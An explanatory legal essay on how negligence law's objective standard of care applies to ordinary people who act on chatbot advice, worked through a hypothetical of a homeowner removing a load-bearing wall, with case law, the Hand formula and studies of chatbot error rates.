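# The standard of care for ordinary users who act on AI outputs

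## How negligence law judges people who are not experts

The standard of care is the level of caution the law requires of a person in the circumstances. A person who falls below it and hurts someone may have to pay for the harm, and an injured person who falls below it may receive less compensation. Judges developed these rules over about two centuries, in disputes about haystacks, horses, cars and door handles. The same rules now apply when an "ordinary user", meaning a person with no professional training in the matter, asks an AI system a medical, legal or engineering question, acts on the answer, and someone is harmed. American and English law differ in detail, but courts in both countries start from the same old English cases and ask much the same question.

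Suppose that Ruth, a bookkeeper who owns a terraced house, wants to join her kitchen to her dining room. She describes the wall between them to a chatbot and uploads a photograph. The chatbot replies that the wall carries no load and gives instructions for removing it. Ruth follows them carefully over a weekend. But the wall was holding up the floor above. Part of the ceiling falls, injuring a visiting friend, breaking Ruth's wrist and cracking the neighbour's side of the shared wall.

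The friend has to pay their own medical bills unless the law makes someone else pay, and negligence law does that only when the other person or company was careless. So to decide the friend's claim, a court must ask whether a careful person in Ruth's place would have taken the wall down. If it declined to judge her, the friend would be left with the bills, despite never having seen the chatbot's answer or had a chance to doubt it. If Ruth sues the company behind the chatbot, its lawyers will also argue that a careful person would have left the wall up.

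### Why a chatbot can be fluently wrong

A chatbot like the one Ruth used runs on a large language model, which is a very large mathematical function. Engineers adjust its numerical settings using an enormous body of text until it predicts well which word, or fragment of a word, comes next. They then train it further on sample conversations and on ratings of its replies, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. To produce an answer, the program computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

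Good prediction requires the model to capture a great deal about the world, and current systems are right about a very wide range of questions. But the model does not have to compare a sentence with the facts to produce it. When there was little training text on a subject, or the answer depends on a detail, the model still produces a sentence that sounds just as confident. Fabricated citations come about this way, because the usual form of a case name, a court and a year is easy to predict even when no such case exists.

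Many chatbots also search the web or run calculations before they reply. That removes some errors, but the page may be wrong, or the chatbot may summarize it incorrectly. The answer also depends on what the user supplies. Ruth's photograph showed plaster but not which way the joists run, which a builder would have gone upstairs to find out.

Lawyers have begun to define AI by these traits. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued a Legal Statement on AI harms in July 2026. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the statement defines AI mainly by its autonomy, which covers an unpredictable relation between input and output, opaque reasoning and a user's limited control over the result. The opacity probably matters most in judging whether a user was careless. Ruth, for example, could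 not tell a bad answer from a good one by reading it.

### The elements of negligence

A claimant in negligence has to prove four things, each of them as more likely than not.

Negligence requires a duty of care. Lord Atkin gave the classic English account of this duty in 1932, in a case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The case digest swarblaw quotes him as saying that a person must take reasonable care to avoid acts that would foreseeably injure a "neighbour", meaning anyone so closely affected that one ought to have them in mind. A dinner guest under the ceiling easily meets this definition, and so do the people next door.

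Negligence requires a breach, which is conduct below the standard of care. The breach must also cause the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it and the link between them is not too remote. Finally, the damage must be of a kind that the law recognises. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a ticket but has not committed negligence.

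Choi also notes that courts often dismiss claims for pure economic loss, meaning money lost without bodily injury or damage to property. Whether an ordinary user can be held liable therefore depends partly on the subject of the advice. If Ruth passes a chatbot's mistaken legal advice to a cousin who loses money by it, the cousin will struggle to sue her in many courts. The restriction would not block a claim by the friend with the head injury.

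Breach is the element on which a chatbot's involvement bears most directly, and it has an old and rather unforgiving test.

### Why doing one's honest best is not enough

The leading case is *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English decision of January 1837. Menlove, the defendant, had built a hayrick near the edge of his land in Shropshire, close to two cottages in which Vaughan had an interest. Badly stacked hay ferments, heats up and can catch fire by itself. Opinions differed on how likely that was here, but people repeatedly warned Menlove over five weeks. His stock was insured, and when one of them advised him to take the rick down, he replied that "he would chance it." As a precaution, he opened a sort of chimney through the rick, but it caught fire in spite of this or, the law reporter remarked, perhaps because of it. The flames spread to Menlove's barn and stables and then to the cottages,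 which burned down.

The trial judge told the jury to ask whether Menlove had used the caution of a prudent man, and the jury found against him. His lawyers sought a new trial. They argued that the jury should have asked whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, because he should not be liable for the misfortune of lacking the highest intelligence. They also argued that "ordinary prudence" was too uncertain to serve as a rule. Chief Justice Tindal replied that their test would be less certain, since liability that followed each person's own judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", whereas juries had always managed to apply the prudent-man rule. The other judges agreed and refused the new trial.

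Menlove was a poor example of an honest but foolish person, because he had ignored warnings and one of the judges thought his insurance explained his boldness. The court could have found him liable for ignoring the warnings alone. But it rejected the best-judgment test in general terms, so the case also applies to Ruth, who ignored no warnings and sincerely believed the wall was safe to remove.

Courts now measure people against an imagined reasonable person. The standard is objective, meaning that it ignores the individual's own limits of skill and judgment. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner to the standard of a competent licensed driver, even during a lesson. American law takes the same approach. As Choi puts it, courts judge the professional racing driver and the newly licensed teenager alike. Choi also distinguishes ordinary care, which is how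 people usually behave, from reasonable care, which is how they should behave. If a survey found that nearly everyone acts on chatbot answers without testing them, that would be evidence of what is practicable, but it would not settle what is reasonable.

This standard treats some people as careless even though they could not have done better. Courts accept that mainly for the victim's sake, since someone whose cottages burn down suffers the same loss whether the neighbour was reckless or slow. American courts do generally compare a child with a careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience (unless the child is doing something dangerous that adults typically do), and a person with a physical disability with a careful person who has that disability. They make no such allowance for an adult's poor judgment. The reasonable person is also assumed to be in the defendant's actual situation,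 with the same time, information and means. Ruth, for example, had all weekend and could have telephoned someone.

### What an ordinary person has to know

The *Restatement of Torts* summarizes the common law of the states, and American lawyers often take the finer rules from it. It is written by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. Courts don't have to follow it, but they often adopt its wording.

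Under section 290 of the second *Restatement* (1965), people must know how human beings, animals, things and natural forces behave, so far as that is common knowledge in the community at the time. Ruth therefore has to know that some interior walls hold up what is above them, but not how to calculate the load on a beam.

The words "at the time" matter for chatbots. In early 2023, a user could have said with some conviction that nobody had told her chatbots make things up. After several years of news stories about invented court cases, and of notices under the chat window, a jury could more easily find that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. But a user who knows this in general could still easily miss the mistake in a particular answer.

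Courts expect more care from people who know more than most. Under section 12 of the third *Restatement*'s volume on physical and emotional harm (2010), a court judging a person's care takes into account any skills or knowledge beyond those of most people. A retired structural engineer who asked Ruth's question and got Ruth's answer would have to use what engineers know. The rule does not lower the standard for people who know less than most. It should also cover what a user learned during the conversation. If the chatbot's third reply mentioned that joists may rest on a wall like this one, Ruth had read that, and the saved chat can prove it.

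Two further sections of the second *Restatement* cover people who attempt things they are not competent to do. Under section 299, an act can be negligent because the person doing it lacks the competence that a reasonable person would see the act requires. Under section 300, if an act is dangerous without preparation, the person must prepare as a reasonable person would think necessary. Someone in Ruth's position must therefore either acquire the competence or leave the job to somebody who has it, and meaning well does not excuse her if she goes ahead without it.

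There is a fair case that asking a chatbot counts as preparation. Careful amateurs have always read manuals and asked hardware shop staff for advice, and a good chatbot is often a better source than either. However, the rule requires the preparation that the particular act needs. A chatbot's answer is ample for painting a fence, but someone has to inspect a wall to establish what it is holding up.

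### When an amateur takes on skilled work

English courts have considered the position of amateurs in several cases about home repairs. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a householder, Cooper, had fitted a new handle to his back door. Wells, a tradesman calling at the house, pulled hard on it to shut the door. The handle came off, and he fell and injured himself. An expert thought Cooper should have used longer screws. The Court of Appeal asked what a reasonably competent carpenter would have done to fix such a handle to such a door. It declined to judge Cooper by his own level of skill, or by what a professional owes a paying customer, which it thought too high a standard. Cooper had done what a reasonably competent carpenter would have done, so Wells lost.

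Textbooks usually call this figure the reasonably skilled amateur. Revision World's *Skilled Activities*, a guide for law students, stays closer to the court's phrase, the reasonably competent carpenter, and explains the result on the basis that fitting a handle was the sort of job a reasonable householder might do himself. The guide pairs the case with *Philips v Whiteley* (1938), in which a woman developed an infection after a jeweller pierced her ears. The judge held him to the standard of a reasonable jeweller, not a surgeon, and he had met it by sterilising his needle in a flame and dipping his fingers in disinfectant.

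For fitting a door handle, it makes no difference whether the standard is that of a competent amateur or a competent carpenter, but an Irish case shows that the choice can matter for other work. *Farmer who carried out sub-standard works on his home is liable*, in Irish Legal News, reports the claim of Elaine Newman, who lost an eye when a glass panel shattered in a farmhouse door. The farmer, Patrick Cogan, had replaced the panel himself some six years earlier with ordinary window glass, which breaks into shards. The trial judge applied *Wells* and dismissed the claim, reasoning that a householder doing a simple repair could not be expected to know the technical standards in the Building Regulations. The Irish Court of Appeal also applied *Wells* but reversed the decision. On the uncontested evidence, no competent tradesman would have put anything but safety glass in a door, so Cogan was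 liable for the agreed €200,000. The law firm Fieldfisher concluded in *DIYers beware* that lack of knowledge or craftsmanship is no defence for a householder.

Under the Irish reading, amateurs are responsible for knowing facts that only the trade knows. That is severe for anyone who works from a chatbot's instructions, since a chatbot can explain correctly how to fit a pane without mentioning which glass to buy. The milder reading holds amateurs only to what a competent amateur would have known. Ruth probably loses under either, because a competent amateur builder would have checked the joists.

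It seems settled that the standard of care depends on the job rather than the person doing it. In *James v Butler* (2005), Butler was putting up a conservatory for James. He finger-tightened a screw to hold a rafter temporarily and went down his ladder for a screwdriver. The rafter fell and injured James's eye. The trial judge had treated Butler as a general labourer, who might reasonably think a finger-tight screw would do. According to the trade magazine *Building*, the Court of Appeal held that the standard relates to the type of activity rather than the category of actor, so it compared Butler with a reasonably skilled DIY enthusiast building a conservatory. Nearly any handyman could have secured the screw, and Butler was liable. The source of the instructions should therefore make no difference, so a person who rewires a room from a chatbot's answer would be held to the same standard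 as one who worked from a library book.

Amateurs should not do some jobs alone, and a recent English judgment gives unusually concrete guidance on how a householder should recognise one. The case, *Christopher Stanley Smith v Turney William Logan & Anor* (2025), was heard in the County Court at Manchester. Around 2005, Sue Logan's then partner, an office worker with no electrical training, drilled through her kitchen wall and ran an indoor extension lead out to a garden shed to power a fridge. He died in 2007, but the lead stayed in place, and she kept a freezer running on it day and night. In May 2018 a fire started near the sheds and spread to the house next door. The judge found that rodents had probably gnawed the cable, and held Mrs Logan and her husband liable for an agreed £350,000.

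He said they had not been reckless or grossly negligent, but were at fault for never asking an electrician. He thought this should have occurred to Mrs Logan when she began using the freezer permanently, when an electrician came to mend a cable that mice had damaged indoors, and when another came to rewire the kitchen. He contrasted the arrangement with running out an extension lead now and then to trim a hedge, which is the sort of thing people may do without advice. Neither electrician raised a concern, but this did not help the couple, because an electrician has no reason to volunteer an opinion on something nobody has asked about. A person who asks a chatbot how to do a job, but never whether an untrained person should do it, is in a similar position.

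The decision binds no other court, and both households were insured, so the couple were not paying out of their savings. But its reasoning is orthodox, and together with the older cases it gives a workable way to sort tasks. An amateur may do the jobs householders commonly do, where mistakes are likely to be small or to be noticed before they hurt anyone, provided the work meets a competent person's standard. The case for using an expert is stronger when the possible harm is grave, the fault would stay hidden, the arrangement is permanent, or the answer depends on technical rules that a layman would not think to look for. Legislation sometimes settles the matter. In England most household electrical work must either be done by a registered installer or go before the building control authority, and the judge quoted a leading textbook's view that ignoring this is likely to be evidence of negligence.

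If the same considerations were applied to medicine and law, an amateur could reasonably cool a minor burn or fill in a small-claims form, but changing the dose of a child's heart medicine or drafting a trust for a relative's estate would call for an expert. Reasonable juries could differ on many tasks in between.

A layman who hands a technical job to someone else still has some duty of care. The New Zealand Court of Appeal (1958) held that an occupier without technical skill must obtain good technical advice and follow it. It left the jury to decide whether he had shown the care one could expect of laymen in choosing the contractor, supervising the work and inspecting the result. Perhaps the central uncertainty for ordinary users is whether a chatbot's answer can ever be "good technical advice" in that sense. That depends largely on how much checking went with the answer, and therefore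 on the balance between the burden of checking and the risk, which American courts call the Hand formula.

Courts judge professionals who use AI differently, comparing a doctor, lawyer or architect with competent members of the same profession. Choi describes this as a standard of customary care, under which following an established practice is generally enough, even if other practitioners reject it. According to Whittaker's account of the UK statement, a professional may be negligent for choosing an unsuitable model, failing to investigate a tool before adopting it, failing to test its output, or not using AI where a competent colleague would have. Ordinary users have no professional body to issue guidance and no colleagues to testify about normal practice, so a jury has to work out from its own experience what a careful person would do with a chatbot.

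### Where the question comes up

Ruth's weekend can put her care in issue in three different proceedings, and the rules are not the same in each.

When the friend and the neighbour sue Ruth, everything said so far applies to her directly. Whittaker, who sat on the expert group that advised the barristers drafting the UK statement, reports their view that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The law firm Mills & Reeve points out that the statement is not binding, though it expects judges to pay attention to it. The Law Gazette quotes the drafters' concession that negligence "does not appear to have been so applied to date" to harms from AI failures.

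The serious argument on Ruth's side is that users cannot foresee an AI tool's errors. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, accepts that people who use AI tools should still owe a duty of reasonable care, but doubts that the duty can be effective. Selbst argues that these tools are useful because they find patterns people cannot see, so people cannot tell the errors from the successes either. If the harm is unforeseeable, the user is not at fault, and the injured person gets nothing. Selbst was writing mainly about specialised tools for doctors, financial advisers and drivers, before chatbots were in general use, and the argument fits Ruth less well. Any builder could have answered her question by ordinary means. Nor does the law require her to foresee the particular error. Mrs Logan was liable because she knew that cables get damaged and that damaged cables are dangerous,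 although she had never thought about exactly how one might start a fire. Someone who knows that chatbots are sometimes wrong, and that removing the wrong wall can bring down a ceiling, can foresee about as much as Mrs Logan could. Selbst's argument is stronger where no layman could have tested the answer and nothing about the task signalled danger.

When Ruth sues the company over her broken wrist, the company can raise her own carelessness as a defence. In *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), a man rode hard into an obstruction in the street that a rider taking ordinary care would have seen, and he lost his case entirely. Today a claimant's fault more often reduces the damages than bars them. Ruth owes the company no duty here; its complaint is that she failed to look after herself. Formally, she is held to the same reasonable-person standard as a defendant, and the *Restatement*'s volume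 on apportionment (2000) expressly rejects any gentler test for claimants.

The facts can look quite different when a court considers the claimant's own care, because a claimant may usually assume that others have taken care. The trial judge in *James v Butler* had said that, if Butler was liable at all, James should bear half the blame for walking into the conservatory before making sure it was safe. The Court of Appeal rejected this because it was not reasonable to expect a man to stop and ask permission first. It is open to argument how far a user may trust a company's chatbot in the same way. The question will matter most in medical cases, where the person who follows the bad advice is usually the one it hurts.

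The remaining setting falls outside negligence law. Suppose Ruth defends the friend's claim without a lawyer and files a document, drafted by the chatbot, that cites a nonexistent court decision. Her obligation comes from procedural rules, and she can breach it even if nobody is injured or sues her over the filing. In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, and the signature certifies that the signer made an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances. Tax law has similar rules. An American taxpayer who understates the tax due may owe a penalty of 20 per cent of the shortfall, unless the taxpayer had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. British law penalises inaccuracies in a return that result from a failure to take reasonable care.

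The wording of the American tax regulations sounds like negligence, but it may allow people to be judged more individually. The regulations consider the taxpayer's own experience, knowledge and education when deciding whether an honest mistake was reasonable. This is close to the standard Menlove's lawyers asked for in 1837.

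## How much checking reasonable care requires

Ruth's wall is an easy case because a competent amateur would have checked the joists. For most chatbot answers, it is less obvious whether a careful person would have tested them, or how thoroughly. American lawyers often approach that question with the Hand formula, which comes from a lawsuit about a sunken barge and compares the burden of a precaution with the risk it removes.

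### The barge and the formula

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* was moored off a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. While a tug's crew was moving other barges nearby, she broke loose and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull, and she sank. Tugs close by had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking, because the attendant who was supposed to stay aboard had gone ashore the afternoon before. Her owner, the Conners Company, sought compensation, and the other side argued that Conners should have had a man on board.

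In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand weighed three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who skips a precaution is negligent when B is less than P × L. Because the wartime harbour was crowded and tugs shifted barges all day, Hand thought it fair to expect someone aboard during working hours. Conners, the barge's owner, therefore had to bear part of its own loss.

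The formula comes from a case about a claimant that had not looked after its own property. Hand reasoned that an owner who would be liable for damage to other people's vessels must also accept reduced damages when its own vessel is harmed. By that reasoning, the same calculation applies whether Ruth is defending against her friend's claim or suing the chatbot company over her wrist.

English courts weigh the same factors without a formula. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords held that a cricket club was not negligent when a ball struck a woman on the road outside, because players had hit a ball that far only about six times in thirty years. American juries rarely see the formula either, since judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonable person would do. Hand himself later conceded that courts can hardly ever put numbers on the factors, so the formula's main use is to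 show which facts matter.

Taken literally, Hand's formula compares the burden of a precaution with the whole expected loss, which is right only if the precaution removes all of the risk. Few precautions do, and people can usually choose among several. Economists therefore use a marginal version, in which reasonable care requires a check if its burden is less than the expected loss it prevents.

### The wall in figures

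The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the chatbot has wrongly cleared Ruth's wall, and that acting on a wrong answer causes $150,000 of loss, counting the injuries and the damage to both houses. A structural engineer charges $500 for a visit and catches 90% of such errors.

Without the engineer's visit, the expected loss is 0.03 × $150,000, or $4,500. The visit cuts the chance of disaster to 0.3% and the expected loss to $450. It removes $4,050 of expected loss for $500, so skipping it is clearly careless. If Ruth then hired a second, equally good engineer to check the first, that visit would remove at most another $405 for another $500, and reasonable care does not require it.

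The result depends heavily on the error rate. If the chatbot is wrong with probability p, the visit reduces the expected loss by 0.9 × $150,000 × p, or $135,000 × p. That equals the $500 fee when p is about 0.37%, or one wrong answer in 270. Below that rate, reasonable care does not require the visit. A homeowner whose chatbot misjudged one wall in a thousand would not be careless to trust it, even though one such homeowner in a thousand would bring a ceiling down. The injured guest would then get nothing from the homeowner.

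Now suppose Ruth asks whether she can use leftover wall paint on a cupboard door. The chance of error is again 3%, but a wrong answer means peeling paint and $40 to redo the job, so the expected loss is $1.20. A decorator who charges $50 to look at the door would not be worth calling even if the chatbot were always wrong. Reading the back of the tin might be worth it, since it takes half a minute.

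Ruth does not know that the figure is 3%, and the law does not require her to. The relevant probability is the one a reasonable person would have estimated at the time, not a rate an expert calculates for trial. She does not need a precise figure because the possible loss is so much larger than the cost of an engineer. To justify skipping the engineer, she would have to believe that the chatbot, working from a photograph of plaster, gets questions like hers right at least 269 times in 270.

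The burden of checking also includes what the user loses by not acting, on top of the engineer's fee. If Ruth cannot afford $500, she can leave the wall up and lose only a bigger kitchen. If a child has a high fever at three in the morning, the doctor's office is closed and doing nothing is risky too. This is probably the biggest difference between home improvement and medicine, and it should make courts slower to blame someone who acted on a chatbot's medical answer in a hurry. A company may also be able to prevent errors more cheaply than its users can, but that matters mainly for how the two should share the loss.

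### How often chatbots are wrong

The error rate matters most in this sum, yet good figures for the questions ordinary people ask are scarce.

The nearest thing to a test of Ruth's kind of question is a study of AI advice on broken phones and computers. For *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) collected 991 Reddit questions about phone repair, computer repair and lost data. Technicians with more than ten years' experience wrote reference answers. Six AI models answered the questions, and another model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the answers. GPT-5.4 did best, with a combined score of 0.84 out of 1 for data recovery in English. On phone repair, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 all scored below 0.25 for safety. Claude lost marks mostly for saying too little about hazards such as batteries and liquid damage. Even GPT-5.4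 sometimes described a technician's repair without saying when an amateur should stop, which the Manchester judge thought a householder ought to ask.

I would discount these scores somewhat, if a reader wanted to put one into the formula. 

The researchers asked for concise answers, so the models may have left out some warnings, and each model had only one turn, so it could not ask for more detail. A small OpenAI model graded the answers, and a larger OpenAI model scored highest. A score of 0.84 does not mean that 16% of answers were wrong, because missing steps lower the score as well as dangerous instructions. *MineCEraft* (2026) tested construction, but in the video game Minecraft. Every model met all the requirements on fewer than 40% of its 723 tasks, while people did so on 90% of a smaller version. Stacking blocks in a game is very different from judging a real wall, so these results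 have limited relevance to homeowners.

Some figures exist for lay medical questions. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, tested three models from 2024 on ten scenarios written by doctors. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases but picked the right next step, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance, in only about 56%. Members of the public who used the same models did considerably worse. The models are now old, and ten scenarios is a small set.

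The evidence on legal questions is weaker still. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a set of models on multiple-choice questions, and the best answered 90.5% correctly. But multiple-choice questions supply the possible answers, while a tenant describing a dispute with a landlord has to work out which facts matter. There seems to be no good published error rate for the questions that tenants, divorcing parents or people in small-claims courts ask.

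None of these tests measures the share of answers that would harm someone who followed them, which is the rate the formula requires. Everyday questions are often easier than test questions, and stronger models have appeared since, so the true rate for a current chatbot may be much lower. Still, an error rate of 9.5% is about 25 times the threshold in the wall case, which is one error in 270 answers when $150,000 is at stake, and no test described here comes close to showing that a chatbot errs less often than that.

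### The checks open to a lay person

A person without training can test an answer in several ways. The table puts them roughly in order of cost.

| Check | Rough cost | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the same chatbot again | A minute | Answers that change from one attempt to the next | Anything the model gets wrong consistently |
| Asking another company's model | A few minutes | Slips peculiar to one model | Errors the models share, and facts missing from the question |
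| Reading the cited source | Ten minutes to an hour | Invented or misquoted sources, rules that are out of date | A sound source that does not fit the case |
| Calling a professional | Nothing (many pharmacists) to hundreds of dollars | Most errors, including those that only an inspection reveals | The professional's own mistakes |

Asking an AI the same question again takes little effort, and a changed answer is a warning, but a repeated answer is only weak evidence that it is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 participants in a graduate computer science course put each question to OpenAI's models 50 times. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time for 77% of the entries, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. It was wrong on 52% of the entries overall, so consistency barely improved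 the odds. A smaller model that reasoned step by step did better, with 28% of its consistent answers wrong against 42% overall. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and the questions were far harder than a homeowner's, so these error rates may not apply to newer models or everyday questions.

Asking a different model to check an AI's answer is weaker than getting an independent second opinion, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. One likely reason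 is that companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models pick up the same popular misconceptions.

Asking several models the same question does not solve the problem, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user could not tell which one to believe. A majority vote of 15 models scored only 84.3%, below the best model alone, and the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17. People's mistakes seem to overlap less. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1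 means identical. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows what this does to Ruth's second opinion. If two models err with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose Ruth asks another chatbot, also wrong 3% of the time, and it agrees that she can remove the wall. If the chatbots' errors were independent (ρ = 0), both would be wrong 0.09% of the time. Her remaining expected loss would be about $140, and she could reasonably skip the engineer. But Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the written answers of 15 models whose weights anyone can download. With that correlation, both chatbots would be wrong about 0.8% of the time. Even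 after they agreed, a $500 engineer's visit would reduce her expected loss by about $1,150, so reasonable care would still require it. The same is true for any correlation above roughly 0.09.

Their correlation comes from true-or-false claims with higher error rates, so it is only a stand-in here. It is probably too low for Ruth's question, because her photograph does not show the joists and every model she sends it to will lack that information. Choosing a model from another family helped less than one might expect. In tests that read the models' internal activity, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading that activity, the rate rose slightly. A more accurate second model is a better choice than one that only comes from a different family.

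Reading the source catches a different kind of error, because the source exists independently of the model. It works best in law, where a search quickly shows whether a case exists. The reader has to look up every citation that matters, not just a sample. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, argue that an invented case can come right after a run of accurate paragraphs, when the reader trusts the output most. They derive this from a drastically simplified model with hand-picked numbers, which shows that such a switch is possible but not how often it happens. Their practical advice is still sound, because one accurate citation doesn't prove that the next is accurate.

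Ruth could also have lifted a floorboard upstairs. That would have taken an hour and might have settled the matter, although a lay person may misread what is underneath. Which check takes the least effort depends on the subject. Asking a pharmacist can take less effort than spending half an hour with the medical literature, and someone who changes a dose without asking has little excuse.

### When the user cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one

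Selbst argues that users cannot tell an AI tool's errors from its successes. If so, there is often no reasonable check they could make. Selbst counts this inability as one of four complications that AI brings to negligence. The others are that people have limited attention and reaction time when they work with machines, that AI introduces security weaknesses into decisions that used to involve no software, and that its errors may fall unevenly on different groups.

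The argument about unrecognisable errors depends on a distinction between two kinds of AI. Some systems copy what people can already do, such as spotting a dog in the road, and anyone watching can see when they fail. Others look for patterns that people cannot see. If such a system recommends a personalised treatment and the patient gets worse, nobody knows how the patient would have done on another treatment. Errors in diagnosis do come to light, but often only through the harm they cause. A doctor who receives an unexpected recommendation has to accept or reject it, in Selbst's words, "almost as an article of faith."

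Selbst infers that a court can sensibly judge only the decision to use the AI. If that decision was reasonable, blaming the user for an error no human could detect amounts to strict liability, meaning liability without fault. He expects courts to refuse to do this, which would leave the victim uncompensated. He does not claim that AI harm is unforeseeable in the traditional legal sense, because the type of harm and the likely victims are the same as before. He accepts that a user must still catch obvious errors. If a system's output directs a drone operator to fly out of bounds for no reason, the operator should ignore it.

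The argument mostly fails for lay users like Ruth, because what Selbst treats as impossible would have cost her $500 for an engineer's visit. The other complications also look milder in her case. She was under no time pressure, and if someone had planted false advice on a web page that the chatbot read, an engineer would have caught that too.

The argument keeps some force when the check is no more reliable than the answer. If a model becomes more accurate than the available professionals on some question, their disagreement proves little, and the 90% catch rate in the wall case falls towards zero. The argument also keeps some force when nothing signals danger. Someone who asks for a recipe for garlic in oil may not know that a jar left at room temperature can cause botulism, so a careful person might not think to check.

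Chatbots make more errors for some users than for others, which creates an odd result under the Hand formula. Rahman and colleagues tested chatbots in English and Bangla, and the best model's safety score on computer repair fell from 0.88 in English to 0.76 in Bangla. Because a higher error rate calls for more checking, the formula requires more checking from the people whom the chatbot serves worse. They may have no way of knowing that it serves them worse, and a court that judges them by what a reasonable person would have known should take that into account.

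The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement takes a similar position for claimants. According to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce considers reduced damages appropriate where it is "obvious that the consequences of an AI error will be serious." Its example is a driver who follows an AI route across soft tidal sands despite knowing the danger and then claims the cost of recovering the car. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) adds that the driver could have taken another route. This is an easy case because the driver knew about the sand, so the AI's contribution hardly matters. Ruth knew only that some walls are dangerous to remove. The taskforce's wording seems to cover her, but it leaves out the probability of error and the burden of checking, which should both count. The taskforce also thinks non-commercial users are less likely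 to be at fault than businesses.

### When ignoring the answer is careless

Suppose instead that the chatbot had told Ruth the wall probably held up the floor above, and she took it down anyway because her brother-in-law thought it looked fine. The engineer's visit is worth $500 if the chance that the warning is right exceeds about 0.37%, the same threshold as before. So a chatbot's warning is worth heeding even if it is very unreliable, although its approval would justify skipping the engineer only if it were almost always right. Ignoring his neighbours' warnings counted against Menlove even though they were not experts on hay.

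A warning loses most of this force if it comes with every answer. Selbst describes "alert fatigue" in hospitals, where software flags so many possible drug interactions that doctors ignore the alerts or switch them off, while the system records that they did. If a chatbot recommends a doctor for every sore throat, a user who ignores the fiftieth recommendation is much easier to excuse than one who ignores a specific warning about a stiff neck and a rash.

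Not asking an AI at all raises a separate question. Hand addressed a similar one in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where tugs lost their barges in a gale because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but they were cheap, and Hand held the tugs' owners at fault. The UK statement applies comparable reasoning to professionals. Its examples, listed in Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), include a radiologist who does not use an affordable and highly effective system for finding tumours, and an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud in a very large set of transactions. Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI* quotes the taskforce's reasoning that AI in a professional's hands is a tool like any other.

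None of those examples involves an ordinary user, and the case against an ordinary user is weaker. A reasonable person who needs to know something has to find it out, but can ask a neighbour or a builder, or look in a book. Asking a chatbot also has drawbacks that a radio did not, such as handing over medical records or a private contract. The argument is strongest where the alternatives are expensive. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer and misses a filing deadline might have learned of it from a chatbot in five minutes. But until there are reliable estimates of how often chatbots get such questions wrong, a court would struggle to say how much asking one would have reduced the risk.

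An AI output sometimes conflicts with a professional's advice. If Ruth's engineer clears the wall and the chatbot's output then indicates that a beam seems to end above it, she can normally rely on the engineer, since a lay person who follows competent advice has usually done enough. But forwarding the output to the engineer takes only one email, and a careful person facing a possible loss of $150,000 would send it.

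## What courts and tax tribunals have required of people who relied on AI

Few if any reported decisions concern someone like Ruth, who relied on a chatbot for a physical job and hurt somebody. But courts have decided more than a thousand cases in which people representing themselves relied on material invented by AI, usually fake court decisions. Tax judges have dealt for even longer with people who blame an adviser or a computer program for a wrong return. Neither line of cases is strictly negligence law, but in both, a judge had to decide how far an untrained person may trust an answer without checking it.

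### What a litigant's signature means

A litigant without a lawyer ("pro se" in American usage) must sign court papers personally. Under Rule 11, the signature certifies that, to the signer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, the factual claims have support and the legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. An invented decision is not existing law, so a litigant who cites one without looking it up has usually broken the rule, whether a chatbot, a friend or the litigant wrote the paragraph.

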